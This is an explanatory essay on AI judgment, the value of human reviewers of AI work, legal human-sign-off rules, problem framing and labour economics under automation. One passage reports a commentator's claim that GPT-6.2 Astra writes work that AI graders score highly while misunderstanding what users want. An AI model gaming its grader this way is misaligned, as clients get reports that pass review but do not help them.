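Being good at other work didn't seem to help, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers, because Fable 5 already agreed 69 percent of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

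The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. Estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53 percent before the discussions. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a discussion website, calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable had done little reasoning and no web searches. Both the people and Fable might do better with more time. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, which should reduce statistical noise, but its labels come from conference reviewers, who often disagree too.

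AI does much better when it can try something and see the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chose an experiment, a separate AI agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert on each problem with less than half as much computing. The uncertainty range runs from slightly less computing than the expert used to less than a quarter as much. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's.

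These results are consistent if AI's judgment is strongest where feedback is fast. In TasteVal, a model soon gets the results of a poorly chosen experiment, but a poor research proposal may take a year to fail. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, verification also costs more the longer the true outcome takes to appear. If human judgment lasts longest where feedback is slow, it will last in long-term investments, legal strategy and the choice of research programmes, and disappear sooner from work that a quick test can settle.

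Even fast feedback can mislead if it comes from another AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, but often misunderstands what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of one model, but a firm that trains its AI writer to score well with its AI reviewer could end up with reports that always pass review but don't help the client.

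### Whether a human checker adds accuracy

Keeping a person in the process doesn't always improve the result. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors were free to consult GPT-4 and were not formally reviewing its answers, but they evidently didn't benefit from a tool that was better at the task than they were.

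*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to improve accuracy where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better. Combinations also did worse in tasks that involved making a decision than in tasks that involved creating something, which is a bad sign for review, since reviewing involves deciding whether work is right. These experiments used older AI, so AI alone is probably better at more tasks now.

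Simple arithmetic shows how a competent reviewer can make things worse. Let p be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

c × p > f × (1 − p)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 percent of the AI's errors and spoils 3 percent of its right answers. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 80 and spoils 24, so the review is useful. If the AI is wrong in only 50, the reviewer fixes 20 but spoils about 29. With these figures, review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 7 percent. A firm could reduce the harm by letting reviewers intervene only when they are very sure, but the reviewers would then have less to do.

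Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and trust the AI too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
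|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be correct. This supports the idea that review needs senior people, but even they were wrong more than half the time. The Swedish mammography trial was more encouraging, since radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it. But the trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists added.

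Time pressure makes careful review less likely. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners are promoted and get less time per application, they search less, approve more, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the review load keeps growing. When it grows 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. An institution that insisted on proper review would have to increase its reviewers' total time by 30 percent every year, which would raise demand for human experts. Naito expects many institutions to keep the formal approval but lose the examination behind it. The rising cost of motivating reviewers as AI improves makes this more likely.

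### Why a person may still have to sign

A firm may keep a human reviewer because the law requires one, even if the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

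Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, to refuse important decisions that a machine makes alone. Since January 2025, California has allowed only doctors and other licensed health professionals to deny insurance coverage on the ground that care is medically unnecessary. In American federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing confirm that they have made reasonable inquiries into it, and judges have fined lawyers who submitted cases invented by AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, no longer requires authors to disclose that AI helped write a paper, but Dougherty and Kiesler note that it puts more emphasis on authors' responsibility for the content.

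Liability would encourage human approval even without such laws. A court can't take away an AI model's licence, and clients who lose money want somebody to sue. The person who signs takes the blame without having had much control, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A company could accept the liability itself and insure against it, which would remove much of the reason for an individual to sign.

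These signature rules guarantee some demand for licensed experts but don't determine how much, because they usually set no minimum time for each review. A doctor working eight hours a day can examine 16 cases for half an hour each or approve 480 for a minute each. Both may satisfy the same rule, but the slower practice needs 30 times as many doctors to handle the same number of cases.

Governments can also stop requiring human approval. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If such trials go well, other states may find it hard to justify making patients wait for a doctor's signature.

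### The person who sets the problem

In his essay for Every, Shipper argues that there will always be work for humans, regardless of the law. Every test of AI, he says, takes place inside a frame, a problem that somebody has already chosen and described. A model that scores high has mastered that frame, but a person still had to create it.

OpenAI found in 2025 that its GPT-5 matched or beat human professionals about 41 percent of the time on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. By May 2026, the best models had reached about 85 percent. But in one of the auditing tasks, an experienced auditor had already done much of the thinking, because the instructions specified what confidence level to use, which offices had caused problems before and how to lay out the spreadsheet.

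Shipper makes the same point about Every's own programming test, in which the model is told to redesign a badly written program from first principles. He says a model told only to fix the recurring errors would score close to zero, and that naming the files to shorten would raise the score. Once AI can redesign any program cheaply, Shipper expects experts to be busy deciding which programs need it, what to keep and how to move users' data safely.

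Shipper accepts that models will learn to make those decisions too, but he expects people to then move on to a harder problem. In his view, even an AI that chose its own frames would choose them to meet a goal someone had given it. He thinks this would change only if AI systems began to pursue their own goals regardless of what their human operators wanted.

That condition makes the argument very hard to refute, because anyone who gives an AI a goal counts as a framer. A shop owner who asks an agent to increase online sales has set a frame without being a software expert. Until now, the owner needed an expert to turn that wish into a detailed project. If AI learns to do this by asking good questions and trying out the answers, the expert loses the work even though a human still sets the frame.

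Early signs suggest that AI is learning to do some of the framing. Choosing the next experiment in TasteVal is a small act of framing, although people still chose the overall problem. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. How much that shows about framing depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

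Patel also addresses the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find important new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. Ord and Patel can both be right. Mathematicians had framed the problem long before, so the achievement is compatible with Shipper's argument, but it also shows how much work AI can do once people have framed a single problem.

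This matters most for the number of experts. Garicano's formula for how many producers one expert can support also applies to agents. For example, an expert might need half a week for each problem that agents can't frame, and each agent might meet one problem a week. The expert could then support 200 agents if the agents frame 99 percent of their problems, and 2,000 if they frame 99.9 percent. Even if Shipper is right that AI will always need a framer, a profession could still shrink to a small fraction of its size.

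### Work when machines can do everything

*We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models what happens if AI can do all economically valuable work. Its author, Pascual Restrepo, who developed the theory of displaced and new tasks with Acemoglu, divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. In the model, machines take over all the bottlenecks as computing power grows, while people may continue to do some of the supplementary work.

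People still earn wages in this model, but their pay approaches the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If $3 of computing could do an expert's one-hour review, an employer has no reason to pay the expert more than $3 for it. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Suppose one unit of computing power could reproduce everything people do, and the economy has 99 units. People then contribute about 1 percent of output, even if everybody has a job.

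This is the opposite of the earlier example, in which a tenfold increase in machine output made human time much more valuable. The results differ because the firm in that example couldn't replace human work with machine work, whereas in Restrepo's model it eventually can, even for review. The model describes where the economy would end up, so reviewers could still be scarce and well paid for a long time before then.

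People could still earn more than the machine's cost if customers specifically wanted a human. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake. It began hiring more baristas per shop after finding that handwritten notes and comfortable seats encouraged customers to stay. If machines make most products cheap, people may spend more of their money on human attention.

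Shipper relies on a similar idea when he says buyers attach status to work that AI doesn't produce by default. This probably helps artists, teachers and therapists, whose clients may value the person as well as the result. It is less likely to help code reviewers or auditors, because few customers care who did the checking as long as it is right. The Starbucks example also concerns hospitality, which doesn't take years of specialised training.

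How soon this matters depends on how fast AI improves, which informed people disagree about widely. Patel wrote in November 2026 that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics persuaded him, because AI research also has many well-defined problems with measurable results.

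The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. He gives about a 20 percent chance that rapid AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, puts it above 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Patel sees current models' weak ability to learn on the job as a serious obstacle because it limits their productivity, and he calls it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

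These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and employers, courts and customers may take years to act on those abilities. But the difference between 2030 and 2040 matters to anyone choosing a profession now. Someone who starts eight years of training in 2026 will qualify in 2034. On Patel's timeline, AI will by then have matched the best experts for at least four years, while Erdil's median would leave six years of work before full automation.
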